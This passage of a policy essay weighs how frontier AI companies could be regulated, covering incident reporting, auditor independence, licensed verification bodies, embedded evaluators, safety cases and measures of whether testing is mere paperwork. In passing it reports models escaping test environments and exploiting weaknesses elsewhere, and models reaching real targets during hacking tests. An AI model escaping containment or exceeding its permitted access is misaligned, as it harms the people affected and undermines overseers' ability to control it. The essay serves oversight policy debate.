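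Feedback from failures is a reason to try specific rules and correct them. AI is closer to aviation than to oil drilling in this respect, because small failures are common. The Governor of California's press release refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Regulators could learn quickly from such incidents whether a rule about test environments works, but they would learn much less about rare catastrophes.

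That depends on honest reporting, which AI companies have more reason to fear than pilots do. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (L.A. Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the suit may well be deserved. But companies that fear lawsuits may let their lawyers decide what goes into incident reports. A law could protect prompt reports of honest mistakes and still punish companies that ignored a known danger.

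Regulators' lack of expertise is a reason not to let them write technical rules alone, but also a reason not to depend on their judgment of each company's arguments. Once experts have written a clear rule, less expert inspectors can enforce it. Experts also move into companies and government. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Ball is now at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, while Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

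It is unclear how careful companies would be without rules. They have voluntarily paused valuable work, which neglectful mine owners rarely did. But both OpenAI and Anthropic let models reach real targets during hacking tests. Companies seem to take catastrophic risks seriously but to be less reliable about dull precautions, though outsiders see only part of what they do. If so, detailed rules would help most with the dull precautions and do the most damage if they told researchers how to study a danger that nobody understands yet.

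Competition strengthens the case for binding rules. Schedule pressure did harm at Boeing and probably at Macondo, and Anthropic cited its rivals when it gave up its commitment to pause. A requirement that covers every leading company puts careful companies at less of a disadvantage. A vague duty is less effective at this, because each company can interpret it as loosely as its least careful competitor does. Wiblin argues that California's rules can reach companies based elsewhere if they do business in the state, but developers who stay out would escape them.

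The way companies pay for outside scrutiny is the clearest warning that AI safety could become a paper exercise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so the credits don't seem to have bought a favourable verdict. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access and computing has a lot to lose by annoying it, whether the rules are detailed or flexible.

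### What outside scrutiny could add

Compliance audits of the kind Illinois will require can show whether a company did what it promised in its framework, and would reveal a test it skipped without saying so. But an auditor who only compares records with the framework will pass a company that promised very little, and may miss a badly run test.

It would help if auditors repeated some of the work. A second evaluator can run the same hacking test on the same model, much as the second team in Gujarat remeasured the pollution from the factories' chimneys. Evaluators can't check a company's judgment that the overall risk is acceptable by rerunning a test, so regulators should not expect honest auditors always to agree about it.

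SB 813, which became law in California in September, requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described what seems to be an earlier version, which separated audits of legal compliance from assessments of whether a system went well beyond the minimum. The November report recommends that the state license these organisations and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies itself, which would be close to the Gujarat reform and is probably the most valuable part of the plan.

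UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. This could keep the technical detail up to date without a new statute each time. But Wiblin warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth. If the deadline arrives before enough evaluators are available, a few overstretched firms may reuse the same template for every model.

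An evaluator who works inside a company could see things that never reach the final record, such as a worrying result that nobody followed up. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for embedded evaluators with broad access. But these evaluators may slowly come to see things as the company does, or the company may show them documents but leave them out of the meetings where it makes decisions. To avoid the position of Boeing's employees who acted for the FAA, an embedded evaluator needs an employer the company can't influence, a limited term, and someone outside the company who must respond when she raises a concern.

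Safety cases, which OpenAI proposed in September 2026 and Schuett and colleagues had suggested two years earlier, would add an argument that outsiders could challenge. A company might claim that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon because it failed a set of laboratory questions. A reviewer could then ask whether the tests drew out the model's full ability, which Anthropic's early tests did not always do.

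An AI company that has already announced a release date will be tempted to write its safety case to confirm what it already believes, as happened with the Nimrod. Reviewers should therefore see the safety case while the company can still change its plans, and should have the time and skill to look for dangers the company left out. Publishing a summary would partly answer Steinzor's objection that the public can't see safety cases.

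### Signs to watch

The best sign that testing is more than paperwork would be a test result that changed what a company did. For each model, companies could report which tests led them to delay, restrict or change it. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are an example. If several years of tests changed no decisions, either the models were safe or the tests were a formality, and after the incidents of 2026 it would be hard to believe the models were safe. But regulators should not reward companies for the number of changed decisions, or companies will plan a few small restrictions just to report them.

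The most direct test of the displacement claim is to measure how safety researchers spend their time. An anonymous survey could ask how many hours a week they spend on documents for outsiders and how many on research and testing, and whether writing the documents ever led them to a problem. A rise in document hours alone would not show displacement, because a company might hire extra people to do the writing, and the writing can itself uncover problems, as when Anthropic found weak safeguards while preparing a report. More document hours alongside fewer research hours would be a bad sign. The first survey should take place before Illinois's audits begin in 2028, to provide a baseline.

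Auditors' published findings would show whether they are willing to report bad news. Suppose a thorough audit of a frontier company has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious failing, which may be too low given the recent incidents. The chance of ten clean audits in a row would then be about 11 percent, and the chance of 20 would be about 1 percent. If every licensed auditor keeps reporting no serious failings, the state should send in a second team, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It should also check whether auditors who publish serious criticisms still get work the following year.
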